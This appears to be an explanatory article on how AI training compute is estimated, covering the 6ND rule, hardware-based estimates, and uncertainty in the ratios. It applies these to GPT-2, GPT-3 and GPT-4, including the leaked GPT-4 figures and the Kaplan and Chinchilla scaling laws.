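# Training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-6 and the convention of a hundredfold per generation

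## How training compute is counted

GPT is a series of language models, programs that read and write text, which the American company OpenAI has released since 2018. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. By most estimates, each whole-number GPT model up to GPT-4 took very roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and people came to expect another hundredfold increase with each new number. OpenAI has published little about how it trained its later models, so the figures for these increases are largely outsiders' estimates, some much more reliable than others.

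The quantity at issue is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP is an amount. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed, and the two differ as miles differ from miles per hour. (Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which helps nobody.)

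A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The model processes text as tokens, pieces about three quarters of an English word long. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into a useful system. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn at this stage.

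When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models. Post-training used so little that, for years, an estimate of pretraining compute alone was close to the total.

### Counting from the model and its data

A good estimate of pretraining compute needs only two numbers, the model's parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D). For each token, every parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so the forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes 2N operations per token.

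Training then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and works back through the model's layers to find how each parameter should change. Every layer requires two calculations on the way back, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. One gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the error. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own correction. Each costs about as much as the forward pass did, so the backward pass takes about 4N. Changing the parameters adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per large batch of tokens. Forward and backward together come to 6N operations per token, and over a whole run:

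C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP. Text used twice in training counts twice in D. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), work done mainly at OpenAI, and later papers still use it. *CWM* (2025) contains a short derivation of the same six operations, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies the factor of 6.

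The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. This arithmetic involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, its ratio to the 2N in the forward pass equals the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent one token inside the model). For a model with a width of 2,000, the ratio is about 4 percent with texts of 1,000 tokens and 100 percent with texts of 24,000 tokens, where the rule leaves out half the arithmetic.

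Large models are wide, which keeps the error small in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, checked the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

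Choosing the right N is a bigger worry. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The unused parameters add no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, those that the model uses for any one token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, and reads 1 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and using the total parameter count would give an answer ten times too high. A rumour about a model's total size is therefore little help in estimating its training compute unless the active share is also known.

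### Counting from the chips

Developers often keep N and D secret. The hardware then offers another way in:

C ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent. The usual measure counts only operations that contribute to training the model, so wasted work lowers utilisation and does not inflate the compute. The small model above needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so one chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40 percent utilisation, would take 300,000 seconds, or about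 three and a half days.

When a developer discloses enough, researchers can use both methods on the same model. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2 70B, on chips with a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results are within 10 percent of each other. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

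Both methods go back at least to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the compute used to train well-known AI systems. OpenAI counted operations where it could. Elsewhere it multiplied chips by time, usually assuming 33 percent utilisation, and it aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. The analysis measures compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit still used in the literature. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. The small model above took about 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

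Number formats complicate the hardware method. A chip can do arithmetic on numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of the bits typically doubles its speed. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knows everything about a cluster except the format can therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of two.

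Epoch AI doesn't adjust its FLOP counts for numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a more precise 32-bit one. This seems defensible for comparing capabilities, since Erben and colleagues report that, at the same number of FLOP, a model trained with 32-bit numbers does only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. It is more of a problem for comparing effort, because a company that moves from 16 to 8 bits can roughly double its training compute without buying more chips or training for longer.

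### What the count leaves out

Training compute covers only the final run. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, abandons some runs and trains models that it never releases. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving this earlier work out of the count, arguing that discarded experiments advance the field in general and do not set the parameters of the finished model.

Counting only the final training run leaves out a large part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of their final runs. The final runs took 9.6 percent of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. Their share of the actual operations is probably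 somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A hundredfold increase in training compute need not mean a hundredfold increase in what the developer spent to develop the model.

The count usually excludes work done by other models too. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for phi-4, which relied on it unusually heavily, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Epoch excludes such work from its own figures, but the EU's AI Act includes it, so a researcher's total and a regulator's total for the same model can differ. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the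 teacher's training compute, but that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Post-training belongs in the count, but outsiders find it hard to measure. Sometimes it is tiny. One post-training stage of Tülu 405B, which builds on Llama 3.1, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. Reinforcement learning can take far more, since the model has to generate many attempts to learn from. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Applying 6ND to the pretraining text alone worked well for older models, but for recent ones it gives only a lower bound, and it is often unclear how far that falls below the true total.

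### How firm an estimate is, and how firm a ratio

Epoch AI records training compute for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38 percent, and grades its records by how far off they might be. A "Confident" figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90 percent probability. Figures that a developer has disclosed are Confident, as are estimates that require only a guess at utilisation. Speculative figures rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for things that nobody has reported. Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as an example, because Epoch AI had to reconstruct GPT-4's hardware and training time from second-hand reports. A separate Epoch AI list of very large models puts GPT-4 one grade higher, at "low-precision", so the grades involve some judgement.

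When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose scores and training compute are both known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would match the new model's scores. In a trial on models with known figures, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, though for DeepSeek-v2 it gave 4.6 times the true value. It also overestimates compute for models newer than those used to fit the curve, because training methods improve and newer models need less compute to reach a given score.

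Developers occasionally correct outside estimates. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes post-training.

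Claims about a hundredfold are claims about ratios, and a ratio inherits the errors of both its estimates. Suppose an older model took an estimated 10^22 FLOP and its successor 10^24, each figure good to within a factor of 3. The ratio is 100 on paper. But the older model may really have taken 3 × 10^22 and the newer one 3.3 × 10^23, which makes the ratio 11. With both errors reversed it is 900. It would take bad luck for both estimates to miss that far in opposite directions, so the realistic range is narrower. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 3 grows to 3^√2, or about 4.7, and the 90 percent range for the ratio runs from 21 to 470. The same calculation for the other grades gives:

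| Grade of both estimates | Each is within a factor of | 90 percent range for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 21 to 470 |
| Likely | 10 | 4 to 2,600 |
| Speculative | 31 | 0.8 to 13,000 |

With two Speculative estimates, it is not even certain that the newer model took more compute than the older one.

When two compute estimates use the same method and similar assumptions, the errors they share cancel in the ratio between them. If someone assumes 33 percent utilisation for two runs that both achieved 40 percent, each estimate is too low by the same proportion and the ratio is still correct. This helps much less when one estimate uses parameter and token counts published by the developer and the other relies on press reports about a cluster of chips.

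## From GPT-2 to GPT-3, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 OpenAI released its first GPT model, now called GPT-1. It had 117 million parameters, and its training data was a few thousand books, about 5 gigabytes of text. OpenAI trained it for a month on a single machine with eight graphics chips and estimated the compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The company published its calculation: 8 chips × 30 days × 12 trillion FLOP/s × 33 percent utilisation. The utilisation is the least certain input, since 33 percent was OpenAI's usual assumption. At 20 percent the total would be 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and at 60 percent 1.5 × 10^20.

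The 6ND rule gives a rough check on OpenAI's figure of 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP. For a model with 117 million parameters, that corresponds to about 118 billion tokens. Five gigabytes of English is only about 1.2 billion tokens, so the figure implies that training made about 100 passes through the books. That much repetition was less strange in 2018 than it would be today, when developers have far more text and it would be wasteful. The repetition matters for GPT-2, the next model, because OpenAI never published how many passes its training made.

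### How much text GPT-2 read

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with a parameter count N of 1,542 million, usually rounded to 1.5 billion. Its training text, WebText, was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had rated well. OpenAI disclosed the size of each training batch but not the number of batches, so the token count D is not public.

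The ratio of GPT-3's training compute to GPT-2's depends heavily on the missing figure for how many tokens GPT-2 processed. If GPT-2 made one pass over 15 billion tokens, its training took 6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^9 = 1.35 × 10^20 FLOP, and GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, took about 2,300 times as much. In 2023, Epoch AI assumed in its database that GPT-2 made 100 passes over 3 billion tokens, which gives 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and a ratio of about 116.

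Both guesses are wrong about the size of WebText. Kaplan and colleagues used an enlarged version called WebText2, which had 96 gigabytes of text and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. At that rate, the original WebText held about 9.5 billion tokens. But compute depends on the total number of tokens processed in training, and 300 billion would be about 32 passes over a dataset of that size.

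GPT-2 probably made many passes over its training data. The clearest evidence is in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with "tens of petaflop/s-days" for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. One pass over 15 billion tokens would have taken only 1.6 petaflop/s-days. The evidence is not conclusive, because the paper's detailed compute table has no row for GPT-2. The nearest entry is a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, which took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, and the remark may refer to a model of that kind.

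OpenAI's practice at the time also suggests that GPT-2 was trained for more than one pass over WebText. Four of the GPT-2 paper's six authors also worked on the study by Kaplan and colleagues, which trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Its default run made 250,000 parameter updates, each from a batch of 524,288 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. This was nearly six passes over WebText2, yet most of the models showed no sign of overfitting (memorising the training text at the expense of predicting new text). GPT-2 used the same batch size, so a single pass over WebText would have ended after about 18,000 updates. Radford and colleagues report that their models were still improving with more training.

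An estimate based on GPT-2's hardware gives a similar result, but the number of chips is uncertain. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that GPT-2 was trained on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. A TPU v3 chip has a peak speed of about 123 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40 percent utilisation the run comes to 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP. But Karpathy's cost estimate uses $8 an hour, which was Google's price for a board of four chips, so the 32 may refer to boards. sharemywin's *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, contains both the number 256 and a correction to 32. Each board has eight cores, so 32 boards have 256 cores, which would explain both numbers. If OpenAI used 32 boards, the estimate rises to 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

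A single pass looks wrong whether the 32 units were chips or boards, because even 32 chips could have done 1.35 × 10^20 FLOP in the week at less than 6 percent of their peak speed. The assumption of 300 billion tokens works only if they were boards, because 32 chips could not have done 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in a week even at peak speed.

| Assumption about GPT-2 | GPT-2's training compute (FLOP) | GPT-2 relative to GPT-1 | GPT-3 relative to GPT-2 |
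|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 15 billion tokens | 1.35 × 10^20 | 1.6 times | 2,300 times |
| 32 chips for a week | 9.5 × 10^20 | 11 times | 330 times |
| 250,000 updates, 131 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | 14 times | 270 times |
| 300 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10^21 | 33 times | 116 times |
| 32 boards of four chips for a week | 3.8 × 10^21 | 46 times | 82 times |

Excluding the first row, GPT-3 took between 80 and 330 times as much compute as GPT-2. A hundredfold and two-hundredfold are equally fair descriptions of that range.

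The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 was probably not a hundredfold. No assumption in the table gives a factor of 100, and the plausible ones give between about 10 and 50. Uncertainty in the GPT-1 figure could raise the upper end to about 75. To reach 100, GPT-2 would have had to process about 920 billion tokens, or nearly 100 passes over WebText. So if there is a pattern of hundredfold steps, it starts with GPT-3.

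### GPT-3's published compute

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. With 175 billion parameters, it was ten times larger than any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. This time OpenAI published everything the calculation needs. The compute table by Brown and colleagues lists 174.6 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 6 operations per parameter per token:

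6 × 174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The rule leaves out the attention arithmetic, which would add at most 1.4 percent because GPT-3 was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and had a width of 12,288. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the same figure rounded to two digits.

The 300 billion tokens include repeated text. OpenAI had assembled about 500 billion tokens and drew more heavily on the sources it considered better. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and WebText2 2.9 times, but less than half of the text that OpenAI had filtered from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio between GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore comes from GPT-2.

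### Two ratios that look alike

GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, based on published counts of 175 billion and 1.5 billion. This ratio is easy to mistake for the compute ratio. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), for instance, calls GPT-2 "over 100 times smaller" than GPT-3. The phrase refers to parameters, and the report gives both counts, but a reader who remembers only the hundredfold could take it for the increase in compute.

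By the 6ND rule, the compute ratio is the parameter ratio multiplied by the ratio of tokens. An estimate of 100 passes over 3 billion tokens gives GPT-2 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3. The resulting compute ratio of 116 is therefore just the parameter ratio of 117, with a small difference from rounding, and is not independent evidence that compute grew a hundredfold. If GPT-2 processed 131 billion tokens, GPT-3 processed 2.3 times as many, and the compute ratio rises to about 270.

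Parameters and training compute also grew by different factors from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-2 had 13 times as many parameters, but if it processed 300 billion tokens, it used 33 times as much compute.

### Why OpenAI expected the larger model to pay off

Training a model on this scale was expensive, but OpenAI had a quantitative reason to try it. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues published measurements of how language models improve with size, data and compute. They measured performance by the pretraining loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

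The loss fell along a power law, meaning that each multiplication of the compute by a given factor lowered the loss by the same percentage. For runs that use their compute efficiently, the fitted law is

L ≈ (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

with C in petaflop/s-days. The exponent is small. Multiplying the compute by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.050), or 0.79, which is a reduction of 21 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times.

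If GPT-2 was trained on 300 billion tokens, it took 31 petaflop/s-days. The law gives a loss of 2.24 for an efficient run with that much compute and 1.76 for one with as much as GPT-3. A loss of 2.24 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among nine equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.76 the same as in a choice among six. Only the size of the change means much, because the values depend on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens, and because GPT-2 was not an efficient run by this standard.

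The contributions list in the GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the scaling study, with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving. It also credits them with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. OpenAI could act on the prediction quickly because language models had until then used much less compute than the largest AI systems of other kinds. Epoch AI finds that this gap closed around mid-2020.

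The study also recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. According to its fit, the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens with compute to the power 0.27. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would therefore have about 29 times as many parameters and train on about 3.5 times as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues found that large models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Under a fixed compute budget, it is therefore most efficient to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 percent above the level where it would settle. Researchers at the time typically trained until the loss was much closer to that level. Reaching the same loss with a smaller model, trained to within 2 percent of the level where its own loss would settle, would take 7.7 times as many updates and nearly three times the compute.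 As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the study's separate laws for data and size appear to favour data, because doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 percent and doubling the parameters lowers it by only about 5. But those laws describe models trained until they stop improving, with no limit on compute.

GPT-3 followed this advice, and its growth was even more lopsided than 29 to 3.5. The reason is that GPT-2 had been far too small for its compute by the new rule. For 31 petaflop/s-days the fit recommends something like 10 to 16 billion parameters, depending on the batch size, where GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. For GPT-3's budget it recommends 300 to 500 billion, so even 175 billion was on the small side. Brown and colleagues illustrate the change of approach with RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model from 2019. It had 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens. A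 smaller version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters processed only 300 billion, and the two took about the same compute, roughly 50 petaflop/s-days. (Research published in 2022 reversed much of this advice and recommended smaller models with more text.)

The bet could have failed, because GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest models in the scaling study, which were the size of GPT-2, and no theory explained why the scaling laws held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends treating such a law as a local description of the data, because its slope can differ between experimental settings.

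Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws had to break down. Efficient training uses so little additional data as compute grows that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take up to a factor of ten, and called that point many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that compute and a factor of six of that model size.

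### What the extra compute bought

OpenAI trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues found that the power law from the earlier study held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure, if any.

The paper allows one direct comparison with GPT-2, on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text. Perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain, fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. The logarithms of these figures give losses of 3.58 and 3.02 per word, a reduction of 16 percent. The law predicts 21 percent for a hundredfold increase in compute, but it came from a different kind of text, so the agreement is about as close as could be expected.

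The case for GPT-3 rested on the hope that small improvements in prediction, such as a loss 16 or 21 percent lower for a hundred times the compute, would bring large improvements in what the model could do, particularly in few-shot learning. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. The model has to pick up the task from the examples, without any change to its parameters.

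On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered about 4 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-3 answered 14.6 percent correctly with no examples in the prompt and 29.9 percent with examples. A Google model scored 36.6 percent, but its developers had trained it further for this kind of question, while GPT-3 had no such training.

LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, had become a test case for whether scaling was worthwhile. Some researchers had argued against expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude, since a doubling of model size had recently added only 1.5 percent on this test. GPT-2 scored 63 percent with a filter that removed unlikely final words. GPT-3 reached 76 percent without examples and 86 percent with a few. About 43 percent of the test passages overlapped with GPT-3's training data, but its few-shot score on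 the remaining passages was practically the same.

The most abrupt gain was in arithmetic. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time. The full model, trained with about 14 times the compute, got all the additions and 98.9 percent of the subtractions right. It also solved 80 percent of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems. Nobody could have predicted a jump at that point from the smooth loss curve, and Kaplan and colleagues had cautioned that steady improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. Other abilities barely improved. Even the full GPT-3 could restore words spelled backwards less than 1 percent of the time.

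## From GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, this time without publishing any of the numbers used to calculate training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The researchers who spoke to Fortune (2023) about building the model also withheld the number of chips. The usual figure for GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore an outside estimate.

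### Two calculations from one leak

Nearly all the inputs come from a single article. On 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* by Patel and Wong (2023). Patel and Wong credited "many sources" but named none. Most of the article was for paying subscribers, but The Decoder (2023) reported that the details were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day.

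By this account GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total. It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and another 55 billion that every token uses. Each token passes through two experts, which makes 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion active parameters, or roughly 280 billion. OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. That count includes repeats, because training went through the text twice and the computer code four times. The 6ND rule then gives:

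6 × 280 × 10^9 × 13 × 10^12 = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

The article also describes the hardware: about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, and a utilisation of 33 percent:

25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 8.2 × 10^6 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Both calculations rest on the same leak, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The utilisation figure was also probably worked out from the compute figure rather than measured separately. At peak speed the cluster would have done 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7 × 10^25 in 100. Dividing 2.18 × 10^25 by those two numbers gives 36 and 32 percent, exactly the range in the article. If the utilisation was derived this way, the hardware calculation is circular.

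The hardware figures still help test whether an account is plausible. According to a June 2023 rumour recorded by Thompson (2023), GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, almost the same total as in the SemiAnalysis account. But if each token used two of these experts, the model would have 440 billion active parameters, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The same cluster would have needed 51 to 57 percent utilisation to do that. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, from January 2023, puts the ceiling for A100s at about 60 percent, so this version is possible but doubtful.

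The leaked numbers are not perfectly consistent. Patel and Wong put the cost of the run at $63 million, at $1 per chip-hour, which implies 63 million chip-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips. They also say that generating one token takes 560 trillion operations, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion. Neither discrepancy changes the estimate much, but the figures come from analysts' notes based on anonymous sources rather than from a laboratory's own records.

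There is little evidence from other sources. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it had trained GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, about a year earlier, around March 2022. Thompson estimates that GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, because OpenAI said it spent eight months on safety work and other preparations before the launch. A run of 90 to 100 days fits within the roughly five months between those dates.

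Epoch AI notes that the AI company Inflection reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute for its model Inflection-2.5. Inflection had stated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the preceding model, Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. However, Inflection was a competitor with no obvious access to OpenAI's records, and it may have based its percentage on the same leak. No better figures have appeared since. Epoch AI's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still uses 90 to 100 days for the length of the run.

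### How large the step was

GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 67 times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23. Nearly all the uncertainty in that ratio comes from GPT-4, because OpenAI published the inputs needed to calculate GPT-3's compute. In *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90 percent range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the ratio between 26 and 140. That range allows for an error of less than a factor of 3, but Epoch AI also grades the estimate as Speculative, which allows for a factor of about 31. The narrower range is reasonable only if one trusts the leak.

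| Assumption about GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 8.2 × 10^24 | 26 times |
| 25,000 A100s, 90 days, 30 percent utilisation | 1.8 × 10^25 | 58 times |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 times |
| Leaked parameter and token counts | 2.2 × 10^25 | 70 times |
| 2.5 times Inflection-2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 80 times |
| 25,000 A100s, 100 days, 50 percent utilisation | 3.4 × 10^25 | 107 times |
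| High end of Epoch AI's range | 4.4 × 10^25 | 140 times |

The count should also include the training after pretraining that taught the model to handle images. This used about 2 trillion more tokens, according to a version of the leak that Thompson archived. If all 280 billion active parameters were trained in this stage, it added about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and raised the ratio to 80.

A hundredfold increase in compute would have required 49 percent utilisation over 95 days and, with 280 billion active parameters, nearly 19 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion. Both figures are conceivable but contradict the leak. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI had wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3. If they meant compute, the company fell about 30 percent short by their figures. The best guess is a factor of 60 to 80, which people later rounded up to 100. The increase was probably smaller than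 the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, for which the plausible range starts at about 80.

### More text for each parameter

OpenAI had put most of GPT-3's extra compute into a larger model, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. By the time it trained GPT-4, that advice was out of date. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published new measurements in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they asked how large a model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

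In the most intuitive of their three methods, the team trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. With the same compute, a small model can be trained on more text than a large one, and at every budget an intermediate size gave the lowest loss. As the budgets grew, the best model size rose with compute to the power 0.49 and the best number of tokens with compute to the power 0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, both should increase tenfold, whereas the earlier rule gave 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

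Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run so that the model settles by the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for all their models, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than if the run had been planned to end there. A small compute budget allows only a short run for a large model, so this method made large models look worse than they were at small budgets. The distortion faded at larger budgets, which exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute. The earlier study had also relied on smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

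Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule on a full-sized model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the team trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. GPT-3, trained with a little over half as much compute, scored 43.9 percent. The paper acknowledges that it compares only one pair of models, and Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test material. But Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects.

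*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the analysis, partly reconstructed its data and found that the formula from the third method did not fit them adequately. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that later work reproduced the main conclusion and found it robust to sizeable perturbations.

Under the new rule, GPT-3 was far too large for its compute. It was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A model with 175 billion parameters should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which would have taken 12 to 14 times GPT-3's compute. With the compute OpenAI used, the best model would have had about 50 billion parameters and been trained on about a trillion tokens.

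GPT-4 made up for the missing text, if the leak is right:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (leaked) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 1.6 times |
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 13 trillion | 43 times |
| Tokens per active parameter | 1.7 | 46 | 27 times |

Almost all of the extra compute went into training on more text. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, so its active and total counts are the same. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, describes GPT-4 as ten times larger than GPT-3, which is correct for total parameters, but training compute is calculated from the active count.

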